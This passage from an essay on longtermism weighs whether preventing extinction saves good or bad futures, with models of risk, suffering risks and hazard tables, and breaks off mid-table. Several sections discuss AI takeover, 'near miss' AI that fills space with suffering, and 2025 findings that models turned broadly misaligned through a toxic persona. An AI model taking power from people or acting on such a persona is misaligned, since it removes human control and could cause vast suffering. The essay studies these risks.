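The critique's other point is more helpful to the case for prevention. Some dangers, such as nuclear war, are there for as long as the weapons are, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity faces only once. A friendly superintelligence might then control the remaining threats. This would make the risk fall within a single possible world, and the difference is very large:

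| Risk this century | Risk in later centuries | Value of surviving this century | Gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20% | 5v | 0.0005v |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1,000v | 20v |

Only a world that is dangerous now and safe later has both a good chance of needing help and a long future if it gets help. Such worlds can therefore account for most of the value of reducing risk, even if they are fairly unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If we give 10% to the last row and divide the rest equally between the first two, removing a tenth of the risk is worth about 2.1v, twenty times as much as without the last row. The usual calculation gives 6.1v, which is too high by a factor of three rather than fifty.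 If the last row gets 5%, the factor is about five, and at 1% it is about seventeen.

Thorstad gives two replies to arguments of this kind. First, a hopeful probability still needs evidence, which the appeals to wisdom and space don't provide. Second, separate corrections to the value of prevention compound. If doubts about a time of perils reduce that value by a factor of ten, and realistic population forecasts reduce it by several more, prevention may be no better than other good causes.

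The second answer is fair, but a factor of ten makes little difference to the astronomical figures that Thorstad disputes. To cut them by a factor of 100,000 on these grounds alone, one would have to put the chance of a short time of perils followed by lasting safety at about one in 100,000. That is a very confident estimate for a question about technologies that nobody yet understands. *High risk, low reward* also sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger, as raising too many issues for one paper. That argument is probably the most important one for anyone who thinks that AI causes most of the present risk.

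### When richer societies buy more safety

An economic argument gives a more detailed reason to expect the risk to fall. In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner modelled a society that spends a growing share of its income on safety as it becomes richer, so that risk first rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one. Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's argument among the best for a time of perils, but objected that the model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when most of it comes from technology, and that it assumed society would divide its resources in the best way.

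Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since published a new model, in which the danger does depend on technology. They begin without any safety policy. At each level of technology there is a hazard rate, δ, which is the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time. The probability that humanity never has one is

exp(−total area under the curve of δ over time)

The chance of never having a catastrophe is above zero only if the area under the hazard rate curve is finite. The hazard rate therefore has to fall towards zero fast enough. If it declines in proportion to 1/t, for example, the area is infinite, so a catastrophe is still certain eventually.

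Stopping technological progress would then be fatal in the long run, because even a small constant risk eventually leads to extinction. Speeding up every technology equally would get humanity through the dangerous stages sooner. In this model, doing so cannot raise the total risk, although it may raise the risk for a while. But nothing so far explains why advanced technology would be safe.

The explanation comes from adding a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard:

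δ = constant × Aᵅ × xᵝ

A is the level of technology, x is the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and α and β measure how strongly each affects the hazard. More technology always raises the hazard if x stays the same. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society could lower the hazard by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all its gains from new technology on safety.

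A poor society has urgent uses for its income and less to lose, so the planner at first spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard eventually falls.

Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the hazard falls fast enough, which requires a number, γ, to be above 1. This number measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them, and if γ is higher, that value falls by more than half. When γ is above 1, the benefit of a 1% rise in consumption shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of civilisation to the planner approaches a fixed limit. The planner therefore accepts less and less risk for the sake of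 more consumption. If γ is 1 or lower, a catastrophe is certain.

With γ at 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1% per year, the hazard in the model starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never having a man-made existential catastrophe. If the hazard instead stayed at 0.1% per year, the chance of lasting ten thousand years would be less than one in 22,000. So the same risk today is compatible with almost any long-run prospect, depending on how it changes later.

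The model also bears on whether dangerous worlds stay dangerous. Suppose technology in a second world is inherently ten times as hazardous as in the first. Once both worlds are spending on safety, and if the value of civilisation is about the same in each, the simulation's figures imply that the second world has only about 1.6 times the hazard of the first, because its planner gives up more consumption for safety. So if worlds differ mainly in how dangerous their technology is, high risk now may be only weak evidence of high risk later.

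If high-risk and low-risk worlds differ in how well people respond to danger, high risk now is much stronger evidence of high risk later. A country that ignores the risk to other countries will spend too little on safety however rich it is, and a world full of such countries might never reach the point where risk starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the old one. It does resolve his objection about consumption, and its planner doesn't need to care much about distant generations. But the model still assumes a single planner who makes the best choice for everyone, and a badly coordinated world has no such planner.

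They also consider dangers that come from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing things faster brings those risks sooner but doesn't change the total risk unless policy also changes.

### Whether prevention mostly postpones extinction

In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) sets out in full the argument mentioned earlier, that preventing near-term extinction mostly raises the probability of futures only slightly better than extinction, such as one where the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049. The argument doesn't assume that the risk stays high, and Grilo accepts that the future has an expected value of about 10⁵² human lives.

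Grilo's main evidence is that the measurable effects of good deeds, such as health programmes, seem to fade within a few centuries at most. If an effort's effect on the probability of a future shrinks exponentially as the value of that future grows, the most valuable futures add practically nothing to the effort's expected value.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying under the post, imagines a new danger that has a 1% chance of ending the universe immediately and otherwise changes nothing. Removing it would clearly raise the expected value of the future by 1% of what that value would be without the danger. Grilo agrees, but thinks removing such a sudden and complete danger would be practically impossible, because reducing a risk gets harder as more value is at stake. Cotton-Barratt answers that this may be a reasonable first guess about which opportunities exist, but that raising the stakes alone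 doesn't make a task harder. Medical care during birth covers about a millionth of a person's life but can add decades to it.

Another commenter, Larks, compares transformative AI to a bullet. A bullet takes about a thousandth of a second to pass through someone, and protecting the person for that long could give them another fifty years of life. Grilo replies that a person with a bullet a few inches from their head has a very short life expectancy, and that if humanity is in the same position, its future has little expected value. But those are expectations before the rescue, and the value of stopping the bullet depends on how long the person would live afterwards.

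A commenter called tobycrisford points out that if an effort prevents extinction in 2025 but leaves the chance of reaching the far future unchanged, as Grilo's view implies, the risk in later years must go up among the worlds that survive 2025. It seems strange that getting better at preventing extinction in one year should make people worse at it in the next. Grilo says he doesn't expect people to get worse at it, only that moving probability to a much more valuable future is harder than moving it to a slightly more valuable one.

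A better explanation of how the later risk could rise is that the extra worlds that survive are mostly dangerous ones. For the two equally likely worlds with constant risks of 0.1% and 20% per century, the average second-century risk among surviving worlds is 8.9% without prevention. If an effort removes all the risk in the first century, that average rises to 10.05%, although neither world has become more dangerous.

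This effect makes Grilo's conclusion partly true. A saved world in this example has a future worth about 10v, a fiftieth of the average. But half of that 10v comes from the 1-in-200 chance that the saved world is the safe one, so the possibility of a long future still matters. To conclude that prevention has almost no value, Grilo would have to be almost certain that a saved world is neither safe already nor about to become safe.

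Grilo wondered in the same discussion whether the probability of things going badly is proportional to the near-term risk of extinction. He doubted that the size of the risk mattered much to his argument, which depends on how fast an effort's effects shrink as futures become more valuable. But the size of the risk and the rate at which effects shrink are connected. If dangerous worlds stay dangerous, most saved worlds will have short futures, and if the danger soon passes, many will have long ones. The commenter finm compares the second case to a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, who must survive one dangerous week at sea and can then expect an ordinary lifespan.

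Grilo's estimate of 10⁵² lives is also hard to reconcile with his position. As tobycrisford points out, if the future has that expected value, deliberately causing extinction would destroy all of it, so a change in near-term risk can matter enormously. For the expected value to be so high, the risk has to be extremely low in most centuries. If it is high in this one, we are in a time of perils and prevention is very valuable, but if it is low in this one too, there is little risk to remove. Grilo puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million, which would be a much better reason to give prevention a low priority than the claim that it only postpones the end.

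## Whether dangerous worlds are also likelier to produce futures worse than extinction

A civilisation that lasted for millions of years could be worse than none if it contained enough suffering. If dangerous worlds tend to have such futures, saving them from extinction could do harm, rather than just less good than it seems.

People who study such outcomes call them s-risks, short for suffering risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the term for events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. For example, a space-faring civilisation might create vast numbers of digital minds to do its work, and those minds might suffer.

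### How the sign can reverse

MacAskill and Trammell write in a footnote to their two-state example that scenarios with high existential risk plausibly also have more threats and more risk of astronomical suffering (s-risk). On some moral views, the expected value of a saved world could then be negative even though the average future is good. The model in which the chance of a bad future was twice p had this result, and Trammell's fuse is an earlier version of the idea. MacAskill and Trammell count s-risks as failures of Flourishing, so a civilisation full of tortured minds has "survived" in their sense.

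The footnote gives no numbers, but in the two-state example, a slightly lower value for badly run worlds would make a proportional reduction in extinction risk harmful. With that reduction, 95% of saved worlds are badly run, and a badly run world has Flourishing of 1%. If that figure were −1%, saved worlds would be worth nothing on average, though the average over all worlds would still be 9%. Below −1%, the proportional reduction would do harm. An equal reduction would do harm only if badly run worlds were below −19%. With the weaker correlation of −0.3, a proportional reduction would do harm below about −11%.

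If a terrible future is as bad as the best feasible future is good, a 2% chance of one in the badly run state would be enough to account for a fall from 1% to −1%. The chance doesn't have to be higher there than in the well-run state. If every surviving world had a 1.9% chance of a terrible future, the average value over all worlds would be about 8%, but saved worlds would be worth slightly less than nothing, because badly run worlds have so little good to offset the risk.

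DiGiovanni suggests that a utopian future may require many conditions to hold at once, whereas a massive increase in suffering is relatively simple to bring about. Bad management could therefore eliminate most of the chance of a good future while leaving the chance of a terrible one about the same.

### The weight given to suffering

People disagree about how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Suppose that every surviving world has a 0.5% chance of a terrible future, and let the weight be the number of times worse that future is than the best feasible one is good:

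| Weight | Average future | Average saved world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 5% | −3% |
| 30 | −5% | −13% |

Only the person in the middle row has to change their mind about whether preventing extinction is good. In the top row prevention is still good, and in the bottom row the average future was already bad. The sign reverses for weights between about 4 and 20. If the correlation is only −0.3, that range shrinks to between about 15 and 20, so a weaker link changes the answer for fewer moral views. The range widens if terrible futures are also concentrated in badly run worlds. For example, it starts at about 2 if their chance is 0.9% in those worlds and 0.1% in well-run ones.

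Classical utilitarians count equally intense pleasure and pain equally, but even for them the weight on pain could be above 1 if the worst pain is more intense than the greatest pleasure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's 2018 essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* gives an evolutionary reason why this may be true of animals. A fatal injury hurts an animal's chances of reproducing more than any one meal can help them, so evolution may have made pain the stronger signal. Digital minds wouldn't have to share this asymmetry.

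At the other extreme, some forms of negative utilitarianism hold that no amount of happiness can make up for intense suffering. On such a view, a link between extinction risk and worse futures can't turn the value of a long future from positive to negative, because almost any long future is already bad. But Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that negative utilitarianism favours the end of all beings that can suffer, and human extinction would leave other animals behind.

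Mogensen also examines the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life makes the world worse while creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen argues that this view does not imply that extinction is better than nearly any future, although it seems to, since some future people will be miserable and the happy ones won't count in the future's favour. In a world with one person, whose welfare is 5, adding two people with welfare of 1 each makes things no worse under the asymmetry. Giving the newcomers −1 and 5 instead is plausibly an improvement, because the same people exist and one gains more than the other loses. So adding a miserable person together with a happy one need not be worse than adding nobody. Happy lives can neutralise some miserable ones, although by similar reasoning they can also neutralise other good things. For someone who holds the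 asymmetry, then, a dangerous world is not worse than extinction merely because some people in it would be miserable.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, draws on the ethics of risk instead of adding up value. Knutsson argues that it is especially hard to justify exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent when others receive a "pure benefit", meaning one that relieves nothing bad. For example, we may drive a little recklessly to get an injured stranger to hospital, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson concludes that people should generally take only those measures against extinction that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it. Taken strictly, this would rule out many measures against extinction, since anything that makes humanity more likely to survive also makes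 every s-risk that depends on human survival more likely.

None of these views is a good argument for making extinction more likely. Trying to do so would be wrong on most moral views, and a failed attempt could leave a damaged and more hostile civilisation, the kind of world pessimists fear most.

### Conflict and threats

Of the proposed mechanisms, conflict has the clearest connection with extinction. A war could kill everyone, and parties in conflict also threaten each other. A threat becomes an s-risk if someone with very powerful technology threatens to create suffering unless an opponent gives in, and then carries out the threat. In 1996, the philosopher John Leslie listed ideas that favour revenge and carrying out threats among the risk factors for extinction. Knutsson notes that these ideas plausibly raise the risk of astronomical suffering too. For example, a state that would launch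 its missiles after losing a war might have successors that torture simulated hostages on the same principle.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect threats of this kind to use few resources, because uncooperative acts leave everyone worse off. But wars also leave everyone worse off, and they still happen. A better reason for doubt is that a threat to hurt others works only on someone who cares about them. If everyone is ruthless, few people will give in to such threats, even if many are willing to make them. The worst case may be a world where some people are compassionate and others exploit their compassion, which is not necessarily the world with the highest risk of extinction.

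As in Trammell's example of the bunkers, it also matters whether an effort prevents a war or only lets a few people survive it. Mogensen argues that, to judge the value of survival, we should imagine the cause of extinction removed as completely as possible while history stays the same, just as we judge how bad a pedestrian's death is by the life they would have had without the accident. But that history includes the rivalries that made the war likely, which could lead to later threats.

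Estimates of how likely s-risks are vary widely. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that they are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, while DiGiovanni considers the worst of them much less likely than extinction. A reversal is possible even on DiGiovanni's view, since the terrible future in the table above had a probability of only 0.5%, a fortieth of the average extinction risk.

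### Tyranny

A cruel dictator with permanent control of advanced technology could cause far more suffering than any past tyrant. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes how this could happen through an AI system that does exactly what its makers want. The makers might be religious fundamentalists who want to punish sinners. Or they might give every living person a planet or galaxy to govern without restrictions, and some of those people would enjoy hurting others.

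Tyranny is less clearly linked to extinction risk than war is. Reckless leaders may make extinction more likely on their way to power, but a tyrant with no rivals left might keep humanity very safe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a tradeoff between extinction risk and misuse of AI. An AI system that reliably pursues human goals is less likely to wipe out humanity, but it is also more useful to anyone who wants to misuse it, and some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. Preventing extinction this way could make the future worse even if dangerous worlds had no worse futures than safe ones.

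Most tyrannies would probably be better than extinction, or not much worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that people today cause suffering mostly because they are indifferent or lazy, and seldom because they are evil. They expect future agents to be far more likely to want things we consider neutral than to want exactly what we consider bad. Indifference can still do enormous harm, as factory farming does. In MacAskill and Trammell's example, saved worlds are worth on average 1.9% as much as the best feasible future. If a tyranny were a fifth as bad as that future is good, it would have to arise in about 9% of saved worlds to cancel out their average value.

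### Near misses

An AI that cares about nothing human may have little reason to create beings that can suffer, but one that almost shares our values may create a great many. Gloor made an early version of this argument and called such outcomes "near misses". In one example, an AI's makers try to specify human-like beings and the conditions that are good for them, but get the conditions wrong. If the AI wants as many of these beings as possible, it fills the universe with miserable beings.

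A small error can be worse than a large one in ordinary life too. An aide to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign says he meant to call a phishing email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Typing gibberish would have been a larger error, but it would have done no harm.

Near misses are rare if nobody tries to give AI systems human values, and also if the attempt succeeds completely. They are most common somewhere in between. This seems to imply that the most dangerous worlds have few of them. But V depends on what happens if extinction is avoided, and here the pattern is different, as these invented figures show:

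| Quality of alignment | Extinction | Near miss | Success | Near misses as a share of outcomes other than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 90% | 8% | 2% | 80% |
| Middling | 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Good | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Near misses are most frequent in the middling world, but in the poor one they make up most of the futures that don't end in extinction. We should expect this if there are many more ways to come close to human values than to get them right. The near-miss argument therefore supports a link between high extinction risk and low V.

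It also implies that alignment research could do harm before it does good. If success is worth 1, extinction 0 and a near miss −10, the expected value is −0.78 in the poor world, −1.7 in the middling one and 0.4 in the good one. Moving from the poor world to the middling one therefore lowers the expected value, and moving from there to the good one raises it by more than twice as much. If a near miss is worth −1 instead, both steps raise the expected value. Gloor recommends first solving the problems that would cause the worst near misses, and researching safety nets such as a simple backup goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks.

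One weakness of the argument is that an AI that misses human values completely might also cause a lot of suffering. Gloor suggests that it might create suffering minds as workers or in detailed simulations of evolution. Gloor also suggests that an AI whose main goal is easy to satisfy would have the most resources to spare for this. A near-miss AI might at least know enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies. It is unclear which would cause more suffering.

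AI development has also changed since 2016. Companies now train language models on human writing and human judgements, so the models acquire many human concepts whether or not anyone works on alignment. If AI systems are already unlikely to miss human values completely, further alignment research would mostly turn near misses into successes. Some of this research aims only to ensure that people can correct AI systems or switch them off, not to give them human values.

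Some indirect evidence comes from 2025 experiments on language models that had become broadly misaligned after training on incorrect data. Researchers found ten internal features involved in the misalignment. The most important one corresponded to a toxic persona learned from the models' original training text, and amplifying it was enough to cause misaligned behaviour. Models that learn about people evidently also learn about villains, and a fairly small change can make them act like villains, much as the near-miss argument supposes. But training on just 200 correct examples completely reversed the misalignment, so a near miss may be easy to fix if people notice it while they still control the system.

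### Whether survivors are well coordinated

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that many extinction risks require coordination to avert. They think a civilisation that survives long enough to settle space is therefore probably well coordinated, and that its members probably do each other little harm.

This argument assumes that danger and bad outcomes are linked. Under that assumption, worlds that survive without help tend to be better than saved worlds. In the two-state example, 61% of the worlds that survive without help are well run, compared with 5% of saved worlds.

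The argument does apply to saved worlds if the danger continues. Suppose that in each of the next ten centuries well-run worlds still face a 2% risk of extinction and badly run worlds a 38% risk, and that only what happens afterwards matters much. Just 16% of the saved worlds that last that long would be badly run. A proportional reduction in this century's risk would then do harm only if the future of a badly run world were almost as bad as the best feasible future is good. If the danger ended at once, the reduction would do harm even if a badly run world's future had a value just below −1% of the best feasible future's. Continuing danger therefore makes prevention less valuable but also less likely to be harmful, because most badly run worlds die out before they can do much damage. If a lock-in came soon after the first danger, there would be no time for this.

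Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and coordination, which makes the worst outcomes short of extinction less likely because those outcomes "likely involve war, violence and arms races". The sign-reversal argument has a similar premise, that conflict underlies both dangers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a more hopeful conclusion because they consider efforts that reduce the conflict itself.

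Their main reason for optimism is that future people will probably try to create happiness much more often than suffering. In a rough estimate of how much suffering humanity might relieve elsewhere in the universe, they assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals that we would endorse on reflection as on directly opposed ones. If the ratio in saved worlds were 10 to 1, a quarter of what they assume, and their other figures stayed the same, humanity would add more suffering than it relieved.

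They add that any aliens or other species that settled space in humanity's place would probably have values less like ours, which should make pessimists favour human survival more. But if there is a 40% chance that such successors would replace us, they would have to be more than 2.5 times as bad as our descendants for human survival to be the lesser evil. They are less likely to be that much worse in a saved world if our descendants there are worse than average.

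### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

According to the option-value argument, someone who doesn't know whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, so that later generations can decide with more knowledge. If those generations concluded that settling space would be bad, they could choose not to do it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept it but think the option is worth fairly little. Later generations could give up space for moral reasons only if they resisted strong economic incentives and coordinated well enough to stop every group from leaving. People who could do that would probably have settled space in a fairly good way anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option.

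They illustrate this with made-up values for space settlement. We might conclude on reflection that preventing bad things matters most, or we might hold a more balanced view. Whoever controls the future might be good or indifferent. They assume that all four combinations are equally likely.

| Moral view after reflection | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bad things matters most | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide against settlement |
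| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

The four cases average −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it. The option prevents the loss of 10 but doesn't reduce the loss of 100.

DiGiovanni replies similarly that futures with astronomical suffering tend to be ones where typical human values have lost control. If people settled distant stars before thinking carefully about ethics, the distances might make it impossible to coordinate later. AI systems that had taken power from humans might also cause such suffering, and nobody would be able to stop them.

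According to this reply, the conditions that make a future bad also prevent people from correcting it. To link bad futures to extinction risk, we need only add that these conditions are more common in dangerous worlds. That is plausible, because the present generation needs the same coordination and restraint to avoid extinction that later generations would need to give up space.

Suppose that good agents end up in control of 80% of well-run worlds and 20% of badly run ones. They still control half of all worlds, and the option still adds 2.5 to the value of the future. But they control only 23% of the worlds that a proportional reduction saves, and there the option adds 1.15. The average value of settlement in those worlds, including the option, is about −29 instead of −1.25. If the danger were a matter of luck, good agents would be as likely to control saved worlds as any others, and the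 option would add the full 2.5 there.

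## How the answer varies with the hazard and the method of prevention

How much worse a saved world is than an average one depends on the threat and how people averted it. In the two-state example from MacAskill and Trammell, badly run worlds are 19 times as likely as well-run ones to suffer a catastrophe. That ratio almost certainly differs between an asteroid and a war. The higher the ratio, the more likely a saved world is to be badly run.

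The table below keeps their other figures, in which the two states are equally likely and Flourishing is 19% in one and 1% in the other. It assumes a proportional reduction in risk. The ratios are rough guesses.

| Hazard | Risk in badly run worlds ÷ risk in well-run worlds | Share of saved worlds that are badly run | Average Flourishing in saved worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1.2 | 55% | 9.2% |
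| Accidental nuclear war | 3 | 75% | 5.5% |
| Deliberate nuclear war | 10 | 91% | 2.6% |
| Engineered pandemic | 4 | 80% | 4.6% |
| AI takeover | 3 | 75% | 5.5% |

### What each hazard reveals about the world

Asteroids and supervolcanoes get a ratio above 1 only because a badly run world is less likely to have prepared for them. The usual calculation is therefore nearly right for these hazards, but there is also very little risk to remove. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* tabulates results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which over 200 forecasters spent four months on such questions. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.0043% from natural disasters other than disease, compared with 1% from all causes. (The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.)

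A high risk of accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of a poor long-run future than a high risk of deliberate war, but it is still some evidence. Countries keep missiles ready to launch because they fear each other, and the same fear could later prevent them from agreeing on how to use AI or divide up space. The inference also depends on how the risk is reduced. Better radar makes false alarms rarer without easing the rivalry, but an agreement to take missiles off alert requires some trust between rivals, which is a good sign for the future.

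Among the hazards, a high risk of deliberate nuclear war is the strongest evidence of a worse long-run future, because such a war could come from any of the shared causes described earlier, such as fanaticism and reckless leadership. War also usually requires many people to cooperate, so the risk is evidence about institutions as well as individuals. The evidence is weaker if one leader can order a launch alone, though a society that gives one person that power is probably badly designed in other ways.

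For engineered pandemics, the answer depends heavily on how many people it would take to cause one. Suppose that one person in a billion would kill everyone if they could. A population of eight billion then contains about eight such people, and a more violent society might contain sixteen. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the risk of extinction is about 8% in the first society and 15% in the second, nearly twice as high. If each has a 20% chance, the risks are 83% and 97%, a ratio of only 1.2. An attack therefore reveals less about people in general when the weapon is easier to make.

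That matters because the weapons may be getting easier to make. In the comments on *Which World Gets Saved*, one reader responded to Steven Pinker's point that lone terrorists are rare. Drawing on Phil Torres's work, the reader argued that the historical record is a poor guide because attackers need less skill to do enormous harm as technology improves. The table gives pandemics a ratio of 4 mainly because weak institutions leave a country more exposed to both attacks and accidents.

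AI takeover is the hardest case to judge and probably the most important. By the superforecasters' estimates, AI accounts for about four-fifths of the extinction risk from the hazards listed separately. The forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI. The tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

An AI race is the clearest shared cause. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States hesitates to slow AI development because China could then speed up, and the incentive to break any agreement is strong. A race leaves less time to make AI safe, and less time to decide what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space. The decisions about rights and ownership could be permanent. In a race, they would be made close to the time of the extinction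 risk, as the shared-cause argument requires.

However, the difficulty of making AI safe is partly a technical fact, unrelated to how well people govern themselves. If the possibility of very efficient algorithms also raises the value of saved worlds by a quarter, as in the earlier example, the table's 5.5% becomes 6.9%. It would be 2.4% with a ratio of 19 and 12.5%, which is better than average, with a ratio of 1. Nobody knows enough to rule out either end of that range. One reader of *Which World Gets Saved* guessed that careful analysis would shift attention from nuclear war towards AI, and away from methods that might produce AI that is almost aligned. The table weakly supports the shift from nuclear war towards AI.

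### What would come after humanity

Hazards also differ in what they would leave behind. TianyiQ, another reader of the post, compared three cases. If Earth blew up, nothing would be left. After a pandemic, another intelligent species might evolve, and after an AI takeover, AI systems might spread through the universe. TianyiQ was highly unsure but guessed that the aftermath of the pandemic would be the worst and that of Earth's destruction the least bad. That ranking makes sense only if humanity's successors would do more harm than good.

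Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) takes a more neutral view of them. Besides the better-than-even chance that another species would eventually replace us, it gives a roughly 50% chance that, if none did, aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. With both chances at exactly 50%, the region would stay empty only a quarter of the time. If the successors would be as good as humans on average, preventing extinction is therefore worth 75% less than it seems. (A footnote adds that whatever ended intelligent life on Earth would probably also make the planet less habitable, which lowers the chance of a successor.)

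This deduction and the link can together make preventing extinction harmful. Suppose a successor civilisation would be worth 10% of the best feasible future, the same as an average human one. Extinction then leaves an expected value of 7.5%. Saving a world from an asteroid raises this slightly, to 9.2%. Saving a world from an engineered pandemic lowers it to 4.6%, because most of the worlds saved are badly run and a successor would probably have done better. The calculation leaves out the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

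But successors might share our faults, depending on why the world is dangerous. A species that evolved millions of years later would not inherit a few bad governments, but it would probably fight too if the danger comes from evolution's tendency to produce intelligent animals that fight. In the second case, a successor in a dangerous world would be as bad as the humans it replaced, and prevention would keep a quarter of its value instead of doing harm.

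After an AI takeover, the AI would already be in place as humanity's successor, and it would plausibly keep aliens out. So the gain from preventing a takeover is the difference in value between a human future and the AI's. Forethought points out that an AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and use only the resources beyond the solar system. It might instead fill space with something worthless, or with simulations of its enemies being tortured. An AI with good values could also carry on civilisation after a pandemic had killed everyone.

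For AI, the link can therefore also raise the value of saving a badly run world. Careless developers might build AI that is more likely to take over and more likely to do something terrible afterwards. If the human future in a badly run world would be worth 1% but the AI's would be worth −5%, preventing a takeover there gains 6 percentage points. The usual argument that dangerous worlds are less worth saving is based only on how good the human future would be.

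### Stockpiles, shelters and cooperation

A method that works equally well in every world prevents more extinctions where the risk is higher. MacAskill and Trammell mention far-UVC lamps, which sterilise the air in a room. If these lamps stopped half of all lethal outbreaks in every world, they would prevent four times as many extinctions in badly run worlds as in well-run ones, given the ratio in the table.

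In practice, badly run governments might buy fewer lamps or fail to maintain them. If the lamps were half as effective in their countries, saved worlds would have an average Flourishing of 7% instead of 4.6%. But the lamps would save fewer worlds, so the higher average is no reason to prefer equipment that badly run governments can't use.

When people survive in shelters, as in Trammell's bunker example, the disaster still happens and also damages the future. Suppose a shelter saves humanity from extinction in a deliberate nuclear war, and the survivors have a 50% chance of rebuilding a civilisation as good as the old one would have been. Average Flourishing is then 1.3%, half the 2.6% expected from preventing the war.

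This assumes that the survivors would rebuild the same sort of society. A collapse might destroy bad institutions along with everything else. If rebuilt civilisations had average Flourishing of 7% whatever came before them, a 50% chance of rebuilding would be worth 3.5%, and shelters would save better worlds than a last-minute ceasefire would. One reader of *Which World Gets Saved* doubted that the whole subject was worth more than a few days' work, because it soon leads to questions such as whether a society recovering from a biological attack would be better or worse placed to build a great future. That doubt seems fair for this particular question, though too pessimistic about research in general.

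Nobody knows how to stop a large supervolcanic eruption, so the only way to prevent extinction may be to feed people through years of failed harvests. We would learn almost nothing about the world from the eruption, but it could still do lasting damage. A low ratio in the table therefore doesn't guarantee a good future when the method of prevention works only after the disaster.

Efforts to improve cooperation do little about the eruption itself, but could reduce the risks of war, pandemics and AI takeover together. Like the earlier campaign to make badly run worlds well-run, they also improve worlds that would have survived anyway. Most worlds probably would have survived, so improving them can be worth more than preventing the extinctions.

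### What success reveals and what the effort causes

The same is true of harmful side effects. The strong world government in the earlier example from *Beyond Existential Risk* would remove a 1% extinction risk but make the future 5% less valuable. Across 100 such worlds, each with a future worth 100 if it survives, this would gain 95 by saving one world and lose 495 by making the other 99 worse by 5 each. The net loss would be 400, or 4 per world.

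It hardly matters here whether the saved world is unusually good or bad. Even if its future were worth twice the average, the government would gain only 190 and still lose 495. When a method affects every world, a side effect of a few per cent can easily matter more than the link between risk and outcome.

Forming a world government might still be a good sign. If, ignoring extinction, 80% of well-run worlds would form one but only 20% of badly run worlds would, then on the two-state figures average Flourishing would be 14.6% in worlds with a world government, even after the 5% loss, and 4.6% in worlds without one. Someone who compared the two groups might conclude that world government is excellent for the future, although it makes every world that adopts it worse and looks good only because well-run worlds are more likely to adopt it.

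The case against the government also assumes that the extinction risk is low and lasts for only a century. Accepting the government is the better choice if it removes a risk above 5%. A smaller risk can also justify the government if it recurs every century. If terrorists would have a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, humanity could expect about 99 more centuries without the government. If the government removed the risk for good and humanity could then last 10,000 centuries, even a 5% loss would leave the equivalent of 9,500.

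A temporary government might avoid the choice. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends clauses that require countries to explicitly reauthorise major treaties and laws. If the government did lasting harm only if it became permanent, a century under it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of that was below 20%. But a government strong enough to eliminate terrorism might be hard to dissolve, so the countries forming it would need good reason to believe the chance was that low.

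*Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that people who study existential risk will recommend measures that do more harm than good, which it notes has many historical precedents. Its proposed remedies include making the field's assumptions explicit and its judgements more democratic. In the world-government case, the advantage of a lower extinction risk is easier to express as a number than the 5% loss, so the people who would have to live under the government are the most likely to notice that loss.

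### Catastrophes short of extinction

A pandemic that killed a billion people might also make the long-run future worse. MacAskill thinks it could destroy existing democracies, and that they might not come back because the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun. He also expects the culture that followed to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas.

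These effects needn't be large to matter, because catastrophes are far more likely than extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The last column below shows how much a catastrophe that humanity survives would have to reduce the future's value for such catastrophes to do as much expected long-run harm as extinction.

| Hazard, superforecasters' figures | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Loss per catastrophe that would match extinction |
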